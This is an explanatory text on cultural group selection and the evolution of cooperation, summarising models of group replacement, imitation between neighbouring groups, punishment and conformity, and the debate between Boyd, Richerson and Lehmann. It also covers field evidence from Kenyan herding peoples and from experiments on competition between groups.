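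When copying is weak, a good norm can spread beyond the group where it began. Boyd and colleagues simulated this with β = 0.05, 500 groups of 100, a threshold of 25% and a large benefit to the group. The norm started in one group and spread through the population over several thousand rounds. Converts in other groups also lost out, but the pressure against them was so weak that many kept the norm long enough for others to pick it up. Relatedness was about 0.2, so converts also met other followers more often than they would have under random mixing. Because this relatedness arises by chance, the mechanism works only in fairly small groups.

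### Replacing groups that fail

A norm can also spread if enough followers arrive together. *Group selection among alternative evolutionarily stable strategies* (Boyd and Richerson, 1990) models this. In the model, groups with more followers of a beneficial norm are less likely to die out, and when a group dies out, people from a single surviving group replace it.

Boyd and colleagues simulated this in 2011 with 50 groups of 1,000, β = 1 and a threshold of 50%. A group's chance of dying out each year was 1.5% if nobody followed the norm, falling to zero if everyone did. These rates roughly match those observed in tribal societies. The norm started in one group and spread during a 500-year run, while relatedness stayed near 0.8.

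The norm is about as common among the new settlers as it was in their old group. That share is well above the threshold, so learning favours the norm. If the settlers came from many groups, most would follow the old norm, and the good one would be rare again.

The process is slow because groups seldom fail. At first, settlers from another group without the norm usually take a failed group's place. With these numbers, the share of groups with the norm initially grows by a little over 1% a year, so the norm would take about three centuries to spread from one group in 50 to half of them.

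Boyd and colleagues report very similar results when groups die out at random but groups with the norm are more likely to settle the empty places, or when groups with the norm are more likely to win conflicts. In both cases, a whole group's mix of behaviours moves at once, and agents don't have to compare themselves with members of other groups.

### Copying better-off neighbours

Boyd and Richerson, in *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (2002), found that good norms can spread without any group dying out when agents imitate members of a few neighbouring groups as well as their own.

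*Boyd and Richerson's group selection* (Collins 2012) summarises their example about drinking. Some people drink although it harms them in the long run, because they care too little about the future. Disapproval from puritans makes drinking less attractive, so puritan groups do better than tolerant ones. But puritans and tolerant people annoy one another, so each isolated group tends to end up with a single norm. If people in a tolerant group sometimes copy their more successful puritan neighbours, puritans may become common enough there to take over. That group then influences the next one, and the norm can spread through the whole population.

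The main difference from random copying is that the cooperative group's influence is concentrated on its neighbours. In the donation game, suppose the groups form a line and agents copy agents outside their group 4% of the time, split equally between the two neighbouring groups. Agents in each group next to the cooperative one then copy it 2% of the time, just above the 1.8% needed to change a group of defectors. Under random copying, they would copy it 0.008% of the time.

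However, this also exposes the cooperative group to its neighbours' defection. With the same payoffs, it collapses if more than about 4% of the agents its members copy are defectors from outside. A single cooperative group would be close to that limit and would probably fail, because contact with defectors reduces its own share of cooperators and each of its neighbours also has a defecting group on the other side. Several adjacent cooperative groups would have a better chance, since those at the edge could copy cooperators as well as defectors. In high-defection dilemmas, cooperation therefore probably has to start in more than one group to spread by imitation between neighbours.

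Some norms also lower a group's average payoff when they begin to spread. In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together, but one who tries alone gets nothing, while a hunter of hares always gets a small meal. Beheim and Bell show that when a group moves from hares to stags, its average payoff falls at first and is lowest when the share of stag hunters is half the threshold. A group that has started to change therefore looks less successful than one that hasn't. The donation game avoids this decline because even the first few cooperators provide others with slightly more than they give up.

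Collins doubts that the process in the 2002 model should be called group selection and prefers "cultural group dynamics". People copy successful individuals from other groups, and once the norm is common enough in the new group, it spreads there because it benefits those who adopt it. This description of what happens inside each group is correct, but the norm couldn't have become common in the new group without the payoff difference between the two groups, so the model does count as cultural group selection.

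According to Boyd and Richerson, the mechanism also lets different beneficial norms combine, because a group can learn one norm from one neighbour and a second from another. In pure group replacement, all of a failed group's norms disappear, including any good ones.

### The objection from local competition

All this assumes that the norm is stable and that learning is strong. Lehmann, Feldman and Foster (2008) argue in *Cultural Transmission Can Inhibit the Evolution of Altruistic Helping* that culture can make helping less likely to evolve than genetic transmission would, if helping is always costly and spreads by weak payoff-biased imitation.

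In their model, a helper pays a cost C and provides a total benefit B, which the other N − 1 members of its group share equally. The group's size is fixed, so helpers compete with those they help. Whether helping spreads depends on the sign of

−C + BR − k(B − C)R*.

R is the relatedness between different members of a group, and R* is the average relatedness when an agent also counts itself. The last part of the formula represents the competition that a more successful group creates for its own members. The weight k is (1 − m)² if the behaviour spreads through reproduction and 1 − m if it spreads through imitation.

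Suppose parents pass on the behaviour and a share m of children leave. A helper's child competes with a neighbour's child at home only if both stay, which has probability (1 − m)². Departures therefore reduce some of the competition that helping causes. But copying by an outsider doesn't reduce it, because the person copied stays and still competes for local imitators.

With 2% mixing, the two weights are 0.96 and 0.98. This small difference matters because, in the version with reproduction, the benefits of helping relatives and the added competition cancel exactly. Costly helping is then neither favoured nor replaced by harming. Under imitation competition is slightly stronger, so costly helping can't spread. Harming can spread if

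C/H < (1 − m) / [N(2 − m) − (1 − m)],

where H is the total harm to the other members. For groups of 100 with 2% mixing, H has to be about 200 times the cost, so each of the 99 others must lose about twice what the harmer pays. An agent that does this becomes poorer, but it looks more successful next to its neighbours, and imitators in its group respond to that.

These results depend on how agents choose whom to copy. If agents judge success relative to the whole population, helping no longer increases competition within the helper's own group. Lehmann and colleagues find that helping then spreads when C/B < R, so with a relatedness of 0.2, the benefit must be more than five times the cost. They also find that if only one agent in the population updates its behaviour at a time, costly helping and costly harming are both disfavoured.

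Cultural transmission can even favour helping more than genetic transmission does when a behaviour affects the number of children and many people learn from one person. If each member of a large group copies a single local teacher with probability t and a random member otherwise, relatedness after copying is t², however large the group is. With t = 0.9 and 2% migration, helping spreads if its benefit is more than about seven times the helper's loss. Lehmann and colleagues therefore accept that cultural group selection can work under some forms of transmission.

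### The reply

Boyd and colleagues reply that their claim concerns stable norms in populations where learning is strong compared with mixing, and that they never claimed all forms of cultural learning favour cooperation. Lehmann and colleagues assume that payoffs affect learning so little that mixing and chance alone determine how similar group members are. This assumption makes the mathematics much easier, but it rules out the process that kept relatedness near 0.8.

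Boyd and colleagues acknowledge that it is an empirical question which assumption fits people better. They point out that new practices often spread through a whole population in less than a generation. They also doubt that influential teachers can explain cultural differences between large groups. In a Fijian village of 210 people, researchers asked residents whom they would go to for information about fishing, growing yams and medicinal plants. From the answers, Boyd and colleagues estimated that two villagers would have learned something from the same person only 3% to 5% of the time, which is far too low to create large differences between groups.

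That is reasonable evidence against chance and shared teachers as the main source of differences between peoples. The evidence is less clear for smaller communities such as bands or villages, and Boyd and colleagues concede that sampling might explain variation among them. They also suggest that the models of Lehmann and colleagues may apply to earlier periods, before people had self-enforcing norms and their present ways of learning.

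The reply doesn't show that self-sacrifice can spread. Boyd and colleagues agree that learning can't maintain differences between groups in a behaviour that no group favours, so such a behaviour can't spread in the 2002 model. The argument about harming also shows that copying successful people nearby has a real weakness, because it rewards doing better than one's neighbours rather than doing well.

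### How the first group changes

The models with strong copying don't explain how any group first came to follow the good norm. Lehmann and colleagues make this criticism of the 2002 paper, whose model starts with at least one group already following the norm. The model's groups are infinitely large, so chance alone could never make a rare norm common enough to pass the threshold.

In finite groups it could. Lehmann and colleagues applied the 2002 payoffs to groups of limited size, with weak copying and random outside models. Without a benefit to the group as a whole, a rare norm can spread if its threshold share is below

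1 / [Nm(2 − m) − (1 − m)].

With 2% mixing this gives:

| Group size | Highest threshold share at which a rare norm can spread |
|---|---|
| 100 | 34% |
| 200 | 14% |
| 500 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 3% |

The high-defection donation game has a threshold of 44%, so even groups of 100 are too large. With the donation game's payoffs, including the benefit to the group raises the limit for groups of 100 by less than half a percentage point, because agents take so few models from outside.

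Chance is one of three ways Boyd and colleagues suggest a group might cross the threshold even when copying is strong. They expect it to be less effective in large groups and where learning is strong. Frequent copying errors would help, since they keep more followers of the rare norm in each group.

A norm might also spread because people copy it along with something else. Boyd and colleagues imagine a lakeside village in which a few low-status fishermen cooperate with one another. The weather changes, fish become the main source of protein, and other villagers start to copy the fishermen. If they pick up the fishermen's cooperative habits along with their fishing skills, the village may pass the threshold even though nobody was trying to learn to cooperate.

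Finally, an event may lead many members of a group to the same conclusion at once. Boyd and colleagues cite Japan's turn from militarism after its defeat in the Second World War. They add that if a few battles had gone the other way, as they easily might have, the Japanese might have learned that militarism works. Such shared experiences can change large groups as easily as small ones, and they do so faster when learning is strong. The new norm need not be cooperative, however. Competition between groups can spread a good norm once some group has it, but whether any group develops it in the first place may depend largely on luck.

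## How punishment and conformity hold cooperation in large groups

Reciprocity can make cooperation a stable norm in pairs, but it works poorly in large groups. Powers and Lehmann (2016), in *When is bigger better?*, conclude that reciprocity alone can't sustain cooperation in very large groups, even when people help those with a reputation for helping or pass on help they have received.

Henrich and Boyd (2001), in *Why People Punish Defectors*, write that reciprocity can sustain cooperation only in groups of up to around ten members, unless the members are very closely related. Yet even hunter-gatherers assemble war parties of several hundred. Many researchers think people can cooperate in groups this large because they punish those who don't do their share.

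### The second-order free rider

*Costly punishment* means giving something up to reduce another agent's payoff. A punisher can hurt only the defector, whereas a player who stops contributing to a public good hurts everyone in the group. If a defector loses more from punishment than it gained by defecting, cooperation becomes the better choice. Punishers must know who defected, which the LLM agents in Willis and colleagues' game do not.

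But punishing defectors is itself a contribution to a public good, because the whole group benefits when fewer members defect. A *second-order free rider* cooperates but doesn't punish. It avoids punishment and gives up nothing to punish others, so it gets a higher payoff than punishers do. Payoff-biased imitation therefore replaces punishers with second-order free riders, and when few punishers are left, defectors again get higher payoffs than cooperators.

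Henrich and Boyd discuss three common ways around this problem and reject them all:

- A state or another institution may do the punishing. But people must have cooperated before there were states, and in many small societies today the state plays hardly any role.
- Punishing may cost nothing. Henrich and Boyd find this unrealistic, and even a tiny cost brings the problem back.
- People may punish those who fail to punish, and also those who fail to punish the non-punishers, and so on forever. They accept the logic but call it a mathematical trick.

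### Why punishing can be cheap

In *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (2003), Boyd, Richerson and the economists Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles proposed that competition between groups can preserve punishment because punishing costs so little once defectors are rare. Their model has three types of agent: defectors, cooperators who don't punish, and punishers, who also cooperate. *Model 11*, part of an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, recreates the model with 128 groups. One group starts with only punishers and the other 127 with only defectors. Every agent begins each round with a payoff of 1, and the round has five steps:

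1. Cooperators and punishers pay 0.2 to contribute, but they fail to do so by mistake 2% of the time.
2. Each punisher punishes every other member of its group who didn't contribute. In a group of n, each act of punishment costs the target 0.8/n and the punisher 0.2/n.
3. Each agent meets a model, which comes from another group 1% of the time. It copies the model's type with a probability equal to the model's payoff divided by the sum of their two payoffs.
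4. Groups form random pairs, and each pair has a 1.5% chance of a contest. The group with fewer defections is more likely to win, and a copy of the winner replaces the loser. If 10% of one group and 90% of the other defect, the first wins 90% of the time.
5. Each agent has a 1% chance of changing to another type for no reason.

The contest rate matches estimates for small-scale societies. Contributing gives no one in the group a payoff, so its only advantage is that it improves the group's chance of winning contests.

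Cooperating lowers an individual's payoff by 0.2, however many others cooperate. Punishing lowers it further, by an amount that depends on the number of defections. If half the group defects, punishing lowers it by about 0.1 per round. If everyone means to cooperate and only 2% fail by mistake, punishing lowers it by about 0.004, one fiftieth of the loss from cooperating.

Defectors therefore spread much faster than second-order free riders. Ignoring spontaneous changes, a few defectors in a large group of non-punishing cooperators double in number about every seven rounds, while a few second-order free riders in a large group of punishers take about 270 rounds to double. Each group has a contest every 67 rounds on average, so defectors can take over a group of cooperators long before its next contest, but a group of punishers will usually still have most of its punishers when its next contest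 comes.

Defectors earn less than non-punishing cooperators once more than a quarter of the group punishes, because their expected loss from punishment then exceeds 0.2.

*Model 11* gives the average share of cooperators and punishers together in the second half of a 2,000-round run:

| Settings | Cooperators and punishers |
|---|---|
| Groups of 4 | 84% |
| Groups of 32 | 70% |
| Groups of 32, with 5% mixing | 42% |
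| Groups of 32, without contests | 16% |
| Groups of 32, without punishment | 10% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences mean little. The 2003 paper averaged ten runs per setting, covered groups of up to 256, and showed the same overall pattern. Cooperation declined with group size, but more frequent contests could maintain it even in large groups.

The last two rows show that cooperation in the model depends on both punishment and contests. Without punishment, 10% of agents cooperate, but spontaneous changes alone would keep about 9% cooperating, so contests add almost nothing. Mixing between groups also weakens cooperation, which falls by more than a third when agents take 5% of their role models from other groups instead of 1%.

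### When agents copy the two habits separately

In the 2003 model, anyone who copies a punisher also copies the punisher's habit of cooperating. Laurent Lehmann and others argued in 2007 that punishment can evolve only if the two behaviours are tightly linked in this way, and suspected that the 2003 result depended on this link.

Boyd and colleagues tested this in 2011 by having each agent copy whether to cooperate from one randomly chosen agent and whether to punish from another, so an agent could punish defectors while defecting itself. They used 128 groups of 128 agents with 1% mixing, and only one group started with high levels of both cooperation and punishment. Punishing reduced the punisher's payoff by as much as the target's, compared with a quarter as much in the original settings.

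| After 1,000 rounds | Cooperate | Punish |
|---|---|---|
| Weak copying (β = 0.05) | about 30% | almost none |
| Strong copying (β = 0.5) | about 90% | about 40% |

With strong copying, the link between punishing and cooperating was unnecessary. Within a group, agents who punished were no more likely to cooperate than others. But groups with many punishers also had many cooperators, because defectors there earned less and fewer agents copied them. These groups lost fewer conflicts, so they spread, and punishment spread with them. Punishment still declined within each group, but slowly, because there were few defectors to punish.

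When copying was weak, punishment lowered defectors' payoffs but hardly affected whom agents copied, so punishers did little to increase cooperation in their group. Still, 30% of agents cooperated, because chance and limited mixing had made group members similar to one another (relatedness was about 0.3) and groups with more cooperators were less likely to die out.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of copying strength, though, because the run with strong copying also had ten times as many conflicts and spontaneous changes. The comparison shows that punishment can persist without the link when copying and conflict are both strong relative to mixing, but not how much each contributes.

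### How weak conformity can protect punishment

Henrich and Boyd use the same asymmetry in costs but rely on conformity to keep punishment common within a group. In their model, the share p of agents with a given behaviour changes each round by

Δp = p(1 − p)[(1 − α)D + α(2p − 1)].

D is the payoff advantage of the behaviour, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and α is the strength of conformity relative to payoff-biased imitation. The conformist part is positive when more than half the group has the behaviour and negative when less than half does.

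When nearly everyone cooperates and nobody punishes, cooperators are at the largest disadvantage the model allows (D = −1), so cooperation survives only if the strength of conformity, α, is above ½. Henrich and Boyd consider conformity that strong very unlikely, because it would prevent any new behaviour from spreading, however useful.

Punishment needs much less help. If nearly everyone cooperates and punishes, punishers only have to deal with occasional mistakes. Let e be the chance of a mistake, φ the cost of punishing someone and ρ the cost of being punished. Conformity preserves punishment when

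α > eφ/ρ (approximately).

If individuals make mistakes 2% of the time and punishment lowers the target's payoff four times as much as the punisher's, conformity needs a strength (α) of only about 0.5% to keep punishment common. Punishment then gives cooperators a higher payoff than defectors.

The required α can fall further if agents also punish those who fail to punish. They rarely have to, because someone must first fail to cooperate by mistake and someone else must then fail to punish it. Each additional level of punishment multiplies the required α by Ne, the average number of mistakes in a group of N. In a group of 20 with the same error rate, Ne is 0.4, so the required α falls from 0.5% to 0.2% with a second level and to 0.08% with a third. As long as Ne is below 1, any amount of conformity is enough to sustain punishment at some level. Punishment at that level makes it worthwhile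 to punish at the level below, and so on down to cooperation itself. In a group of 100, Ne would be 2, so each additional level would double the required α.

The formula for the first level doesn't contain group size, partly because Henrich and Boyd scale payoff differences by the largest one possible. In a large group, that is the loss from being punished by everyone, and the cost of punishing a few mistakes is small relative to that loss. If imitators responded to the absolute size of the cost instead, larger groups would need more conformity because they have more mistakes to punish.

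Punishment must also be severe enough to deter defection, but conformity can partly make up for weak punishment. If the expected punishment is 90% of the cost of cooperating, a conformity strength (α) of about 9% is enough to maintain cooperation, but α has to be a third if the punishment is only half the cost. Henrich and Boyd suggest that conformity may be why Americans pay more tax than fear of penalties would explain.

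None of this explains how cooperation and punishment first become common. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a group in which nobody cooperates or punishes is also stable, and conformity makes it more stable. They rely on cultural group selection to spread the cooperative outcome from one group to others.

### Does conformity help cooperation or hinder it?

Lehmann and Feldman (2008), in *The co-evolution of culturally inherited altruistic helping and cultural transmission*, argue that conformity is a serious obstacle to cooperation that is still rare. In their model, helpers pay a cost to provide a benefit that the other members of their group share. After each generation the groups dissolve, and the offspring form new groups at random. Some agents then reconsider whether to help by looking at their new group. If a share x of the group helps, a conformist becomes a helper with probability

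x⁵ / [x⁵ + (1 − x)⁵].

In a group of five with one helper, this is only 0.1%. With two helpers it is 12%, and with three it is 88%.

Helpers disappeared even when they started as 20% of the population and gave up only a hundredth of the benefit they provided. A simplified case in which everyone is a conformist shows why. Conformity adds helpers in the random groups where they are the majority, but most groups have a majority of non-helpers, so a single round of copying reduces helpers from 20% to about 8%. Members of the same group are now very similar (relatedness is about 0.62), and groups with helpers have more offspring, but this raises the share of helpers to only about 12%.

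When agents instead copied random members of their group, helping behavior spread at the same cost and benefit. It could also spread when many agents in a group copied one randomly chosen leader, who was as likely to help as anyone else. Lehmann and Feldman conclude that helping is more likely to come from copying leaders than from copying popular behavior.

Boyd and colleagues reply that conformity can't keep groups different if they break up every generation. A group that happens to have many helpers does well, but its offspring scatter among groups where helping is rare. If groups stay together and mix little, conformity can keep helping common in one of them long enough for it to spread through group replacement or imitation by neighbours. They agree that chance or some other event must first make helping common in that group.

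The objection and the reply are compatible. Conformity strengthens whatever is already common, so its overall effect depends on where cooperation starts and how it spreads between groups.

Molleman, Quiñones and Weissing (2013), in *Cultural evolution of cooperation*, compared several ways of learning from others in a single model, with 50 groups of 20 agents who play a one-shot public goods game with multiplier 3. An agent can learn from its own group by comparing payoffs with another member or by following a second rule, which is to copy a random member, the group's leader or the majority of three random members. The payoff comparisons are noisy but strongly favour defection. A cooperator who compares itself with a defector switches about 84% of the time, and a defector who compares itself with a cooperator switches only 16% of the time.

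Agents also compare their group's success with another group's. The model has two versions of what happens when the other group seems to be doing better. In the first, which Molleman and colleagues call contagion, the agent copies a random member of that group, a form of group-level imitation. In the second, the agent's whole group may become a copy of the other group, as in group replacement. The researchers made replacement 20 times rarer than contagion, so that both versions change the same number of agents on average.

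Starting from one cooperative group, they found:

- Conformity hindered cooperation under contagion. An agent who picks up cooperation from another group is alone among defectors, so any three members it looks at will defect and it switches back.
- Conformity could help under replacement, because the copied group starts with a cooperative majority. It helped most when contact between groups was rare and agents seldom compared payoffs within their group. With more contact, defectors arrived from outside faster than conformity could remove them.
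- Copying a leader helped in both versions.

These effects were modest compared with the effect of payoff-biased imitation. When agents nearly always compared payoffs within their group, cooperation disappeared unless group replacement was strong. When every group started with only defectors, conformity hindered cooperation even under replacement, although agents spontaneously switched 1% of the time. This supports Lehmann and Feldman's account of how cooperation originates, while the replacement results support Boyd and colleagues' account of how it can last.

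Restricting contact to neighbouring groups slowed the process but didn't change the outcome, which seems to contradict Boyd and Richerson's 2002 model. The results probably differ because cooperators in that model earned more than defectors once cooperation was common in their group, while cooperators in this experiment always earn less. The experiment also has no punishment, so conformity has to protect cooperation directly, and Henrich and Boyd had already argued that only very strong conformity can do that. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about their proposal that weak conformity protects punishment.

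### Punishment can support bad norms too

Boyd and Richerson's 1992 paper *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* models agents who punish anyone who breaks the group's rule and anyone who fails to punish. Following the rule is then in each member's interest, whatever the rule is.

In Henrich and Boyd's model, too, the benefit of cooperation doesn't appear in any of the conditions for stability. Those conditions depend only on how much people lose through the behaviour, how severe the punishment is, how often people make mistakes and how strongly they conform. A rule that made everyone destroy a fifth of their harvest would be as stable as one that made them give it to a common store, if the loss to each person were the same.

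Punishment therefore doesn't explain why groups would have cooperative rules rather than useless or harmful ones. In the 2003 model, contests between groups favor the cooperative rules. A group that enforced contributions would be more likely to win than a group of defectors, but a group that enforced a pointless sacrifice would not. Still, a group can keep enforcing a bad rule until a better group replaces or influences it.

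### Punishment without group selection

In *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015) argue that punishment can evolve because it benefits the punishers. Boyd and Richerson found in 1992 that this was possible if punishment made defectors cooperate later. Punishers did better than everyone else when they were rare, but as they became more common, second-order free riders, who cooperated but didn't punish, gained more from them. The population ended up as a mixture of punishers, second-order free riders and defectors. Henrich and Boyd mention this result but note that punishment can't become more than moderately common this way.

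Krasnow and colleagues argue that a moderate amount is enough. They change three assumptions of earlier models:

- Agents punish with some probability instead of punishing every defector every time.
- An agent remembers who has punished it and cooperates whenever one of those agents is in its group.
- In some simulations, agents move between temporary groups instead of staying in one, so they keep meeting defectors they haven't yet punished.

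In each round, a cooperator gives up 1 unit of payoff to give every member of its group, including itself, a benefit of between 0.2 and 1. A punisher gives up 1 unit to take 0.9 from its target. Agents inherit a probability of punishing and a probability of cooperating without prior punishment, and both start at around 10%. Agents with higher payoffs have more offspring, which join new groups at random, so no group replaces or copies another.

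In groups of 20 with a benefit of 0.8, agents evolved to punish only about 10% of the defections they saw, but they cooperated at least 90% of the time. This low rate is enough because many agents can punish each defection. At that rate, in a group of 25, the chance that at least one of the other 24 members punishes a given defection is about 92%.

When the benefit is 0.8, a punisher makes up what it lost by punishing after only two further rounds with someone who would otherwise have kept defecting. In the simulations, two agents could expect to meet 16 to 100 more times. Second-order free riders also benefit, but they can't count on someone else having already punished the same defector. When Krasnow and colleagues removed the agents' memory, so that punishment could no longer change anyone's later behaviour, the average probability of punishing fell from 7.9% to 1.4%.

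In small groups, this is a real alternative to group selection. It also explains how punishment might begin, whereas the 2003 and 2011 simulations start with a group that already punishes.

It is less convincing for large groups, because the largest groups in the simulations had 25 members and the benefit to each member didn't shrink as groups grew. With a benefit of 0.8 in a group of 20, each unit contributed produces 16 units in total. In a public goods game with multiplier 2, each member would receive only 0.1. A punisher would then need ten further rounds with the defector to make up for what it lost by punishing, and 500 in a group of 1,000. Powers and Lehmann point out that this problem arises whenever a contribution produces a fixed total benefit, because each member's share then falls in proportion to group size, and so does a punisher's reward for making someone contribute.

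Krasnow and colleagues' approach might also explain why agents enforce useful norms. A punisher gains nothing from making others perform a pointless sacrifice, but it gains from making them contribute to something it shares in. The model can't test this, because its agents can punish only defectors. If agents could punish anyone, some might use punishment to make others work solely for their benefit.

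## The evidence from human groups

Cultural group selection requires that neighbouring groups differ, that some groups fail or imitate others, and that norms affect how well a group does. Researchers have looked for each of these conditions in human societies, but have rarely studied all three in one place.

### How much neighbouring groups differ

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath compared neighbouring countries by culture and by genes. For culture, they used the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their attitudes and beliefs, and calculated the share of the variation in answers that lies between neighbours (F_ST). Khan's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* uses their median values to work out when a behaviour that harms the individual but helps the group can spread. The group's net gain has to be about 14 times the individual's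 loss if the behaviour is cultural (F_ST of roughly 0.066), and about 312 times if it is genetic (F_ST of roughly 0.003).

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, studied four much smaller societies, the Borana, Rendille, Samburu and Turkana, who herd livestock in northern Kenya. They asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about how one should behave in matters such as cattle raiding, punishment and family life. The table shows the F_ST values from both studies and the benefit a costly behaviour would need to meet the condition F_ST > c/b.

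| Comparison | F_ST | Benefit needed, as a multiple of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Genes, neighbouring countries (median) | 0.003 | over 300 |
| Culture, neighbouring countries (median) | 0.066 | 15 |
| Culture, clans and territorial sections of one Kenyan people | 0.002 to 0.058 | 17 to 500 |
| Culture, different Kenyan peoples | 0.087 to 0.215 | 5 to 11 |

These groups differ more in culture than in genes, but even the largest cultural difference wouldn't be enough for forms of altruism that require a large sacrifice. Altruism in a single round of the public goods game with multiplier 2, for instance, requires an F_ST of 0.5.

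Smaller differences between groups help cooperation more when people play repeatedly. In the high-defection donation game, tit-for-tat needs a 44% share to spread. An F_ST of 0.215 would lower that threshold to about 14%, and an F_ST of 0.066 would lower it to about 37%.

Modern populations may be a poor guide to the distant past. Bell and colleagues acknowledged that groups in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago, were much smaller, so chance would have made them differ more genetically. But they doubted that neighbouring groups ever had a genetic F_ST as high as 0.076, the baseline the economist Samuel Bowles used in his work on genetic group selection. Handley and Mathew cite a recent study of 27 adjacent ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in which the highest genetic F_ST was 0.002.

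A more serious objection is that a high F_ST can arise without distinct cultural groups. In 2016 Richerson and colleagues surveyed the evidence for cultural group selection and took large cultural F_ST values as a sign that culture varies by group. Ross and Atkinson (2016), in *Cultural differentiation does not entail group-level structure*, reply that culture can produce the same values by changing gradually with distance. In a row of villages where each dialect differs slightly from the next, the villages at the two ends differ a great deal, so their F_ST is high. But no boundary divides the row into groups, and the neighbours that might compete are nearly the same. Fuentes and Kissel (2016) also think that the survey misapplies F_ST.

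The Kenyan data don't rule this out, since cultural F_ST has a correlation of 0.93 with geographic distance. Still, the four peoples speak different languages, have separate identities, and compete for the same pastures and water. So the premise that competing groups differ in culture seems sound for peoples like these, but a high F_ST alone doesn't establish it elsewhere.

Cultural group selection also requires differences between groups to survive migration. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, report that most migrants keep parts of their heritage culture and adopt parts of the majority's. The effect on cultural group selection depends on which parts they adopt. Differences in cooperation remain intact if migrants learn the local rules about sharing and punishment, even if they keep their own cuisine, but shrink if migrants adopt the local cuisine and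 keep their own rules.

### How often groups fail

*Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) used records from New Guinea to estimate how often groups die out. Turchin reports in *The New Guinea Puzzle* that 18% of Mae Enga clans disappeared in each 25-year generation. Typically, a clan lost a war against a neighbour, and most of its members scattered to other clans where they had relatives. Rates in other ethnic groups ranged from 1.6% to 31.3% per generation, with a median of 16.7%. Soltis and colleagues used such rates to derive the estimate, which Henrich cites, that a beneficial trait takes 500 to 1,000 years to spread.

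A simple calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that only groups without the norm fail, and a random surviving group fills each empty place. At the median extinction rate, a norm that starts in one group out of 50 reaches half of the groups after five to six centuries and 90% after about three more centuries. It reaches half in about 260 years at the highest rate and about 6,000 years at the lowest. Actual spread would be slower, because groups with the norm sometimes fail too. The yearly extinction rate of 1.5% in Boyd and colleagues' simulation corresponds to the top of the New Guinea range.

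Group replacement could therefore have shaped human norms over thousands of years, but it can't explain changes within a few generations. Those would have to come from imitation or migration.

Turchin points out that clans in New Guinea often die out, but whole cultures rarely do. In Kenya, clans of the same people differ from each other much less than separate peoples do. If the same is true in New Guinea, the groups that die out most often are also the most alike, so their failure does little to spread one norm at the expense of another.

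Imitation between groups is faster but less complete. Santana, Patel and colleagues (2016) note that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits. Their example is religious syncretism, the blending of elements from different religions. They argue that cultural group selection may not explain why a group adopts one trait rather than another. For instance, a group may copy a rival's rituals but ignore the rules that made the rival strong.

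### Whether cooperation follows cultural boundaries

If competition between cultural groups has shaped norms, the norms should favour cooperation within those groups. Handley and Mathew give the example of two populations of herders. One forbids stealing livestock from anyone who follows the same norm, while the other forbids stealing only from relatives. The second population loses more to internal theft, so it should decline or adopt the first population's rule. Over time, the people a norm protects should come to match the people who share it.

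To test this, they had participants judge whether the main character acted rightly in 16 short stories. In each story, the character could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing animals. Depending on the version, the stranger belonged to the same clan, another clan of the same people, or another people. For the Turkana, further versions used territorial sections. Each participant heard only one version.

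Participants were much less likely to approve of cooperation with strangers from culturally distant groups. An increase in F_ST from 0.05 to 0.15 nearly halved the predicted approval. Geographic distance had no significant effect of its own.

Despite its many participants, the study compares only a few levels of cultural distance. Everyone who heard about a stranger from another people was assigned the same F_ST value, the average for all six pairs of peoples, except the Rendille who heard about a Samburu. Much of the result may simply be that people feel more obliged to their own people than to others. With so few levels and such a high correlation between distance and F_ST, it's also hard to separate the effects of the two.

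Handley and Mathew repeated the analysis with separate F_ST values for five kinds of norm. Differences in raiding norms predicted cooperation best, followed by differences in cultural markers, such as customs that show which group a person belongs to. Differences in norms about cooperation, crime and family life had no significant effect. Because raids decide who controls animals and pasture, Handley and Mathew see the raiding result as a further sign of competition between groups, although they say they couldn't have predicted it.

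In one exception, the Rendille approved of cooperating with the Samburu more often than with another Rendille clan, even though the other clan is culturally closer to them. The Rendille are few and militarily weak, and they depend on good relations with the more numerous Samburu. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have worked out this norm deliberately.

The study measures what people approve of, not what they do. Its results fit the theory well, but they show only the outcome of the supposed process, so they can't show that groups with narrower norms lost out.

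### What happens when researchers make groups compete

Experiments can create competition between groups directly. Eckel, Fatas and colleagues (2016), in *Group-Level Selection Increases Cooperation in the Public Goods Game*, had groups play a public goods game in which the lowest-earning groups became "extinct" and could no longer play. Contributions became very high. They also ran versions in which players could compare groups but no group went extinct, and versions in which the least successful individuals dropped out instead of whole groups.

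Less drastic competition also increases cooperation. In *Between-group competition and human cooperation*, rivalry between groups greatly increased contributions even though players joined new groups in every round and so could not build up reciprocity. Average earnings rose as well, whereas in many experiments with punishment the cost of punishing outweighs the gains from cooperation. In *The Inter-Group Comparison*, Böhm and Rockenbach (2013) found that contributions rose when players merely saw another group's results, although neither group could affect the other's earnings.

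One study found that stronger competition between firms increased cooperation within them. Handley and Mathew consider it the most direct support for cultural group selection from outside the laboratory before their own study.

These experiments show that people cooperate more when their group has rivals. But cultural group selection is a claim about which norms survive, and players who contribute to stay in the game are responding to an incentive. With the same norms, they would cooperate more under competition even if no group ever copied or replaced another. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that cooperation helps groups compete than that competition spreads cooperative norms.

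### Repetition and group competition together

Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, studied repeated interaction and group competition separately and in combination, first in a model and then in an experiment with the same game. (A later study repeats the design with language models.)

Two players each receive 1 unit. The first can transfer any part of it to the second, who receives double the amount. The second can then transfer any part of its own unit to the first, who also receives double. If both transfer everything, each ends up with 2, and if neither transfers anything, each keeps 1. The game is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, except that players can cooperate to any degree.

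A strategy consists of an opening transfer and a rule for responding to the partner's last transfer. The important kinds of rule are:

- **Perfect reciprocity:** transfer exactly what the partner did.
- **Escalating reciprocity:** transfer more than the partner did, if possible. Two escalators end up cooperating fully.
- **De-escalating reciprocity:** transfer less than the partner did, if possible. Two de-escalators end up transferring nothing.
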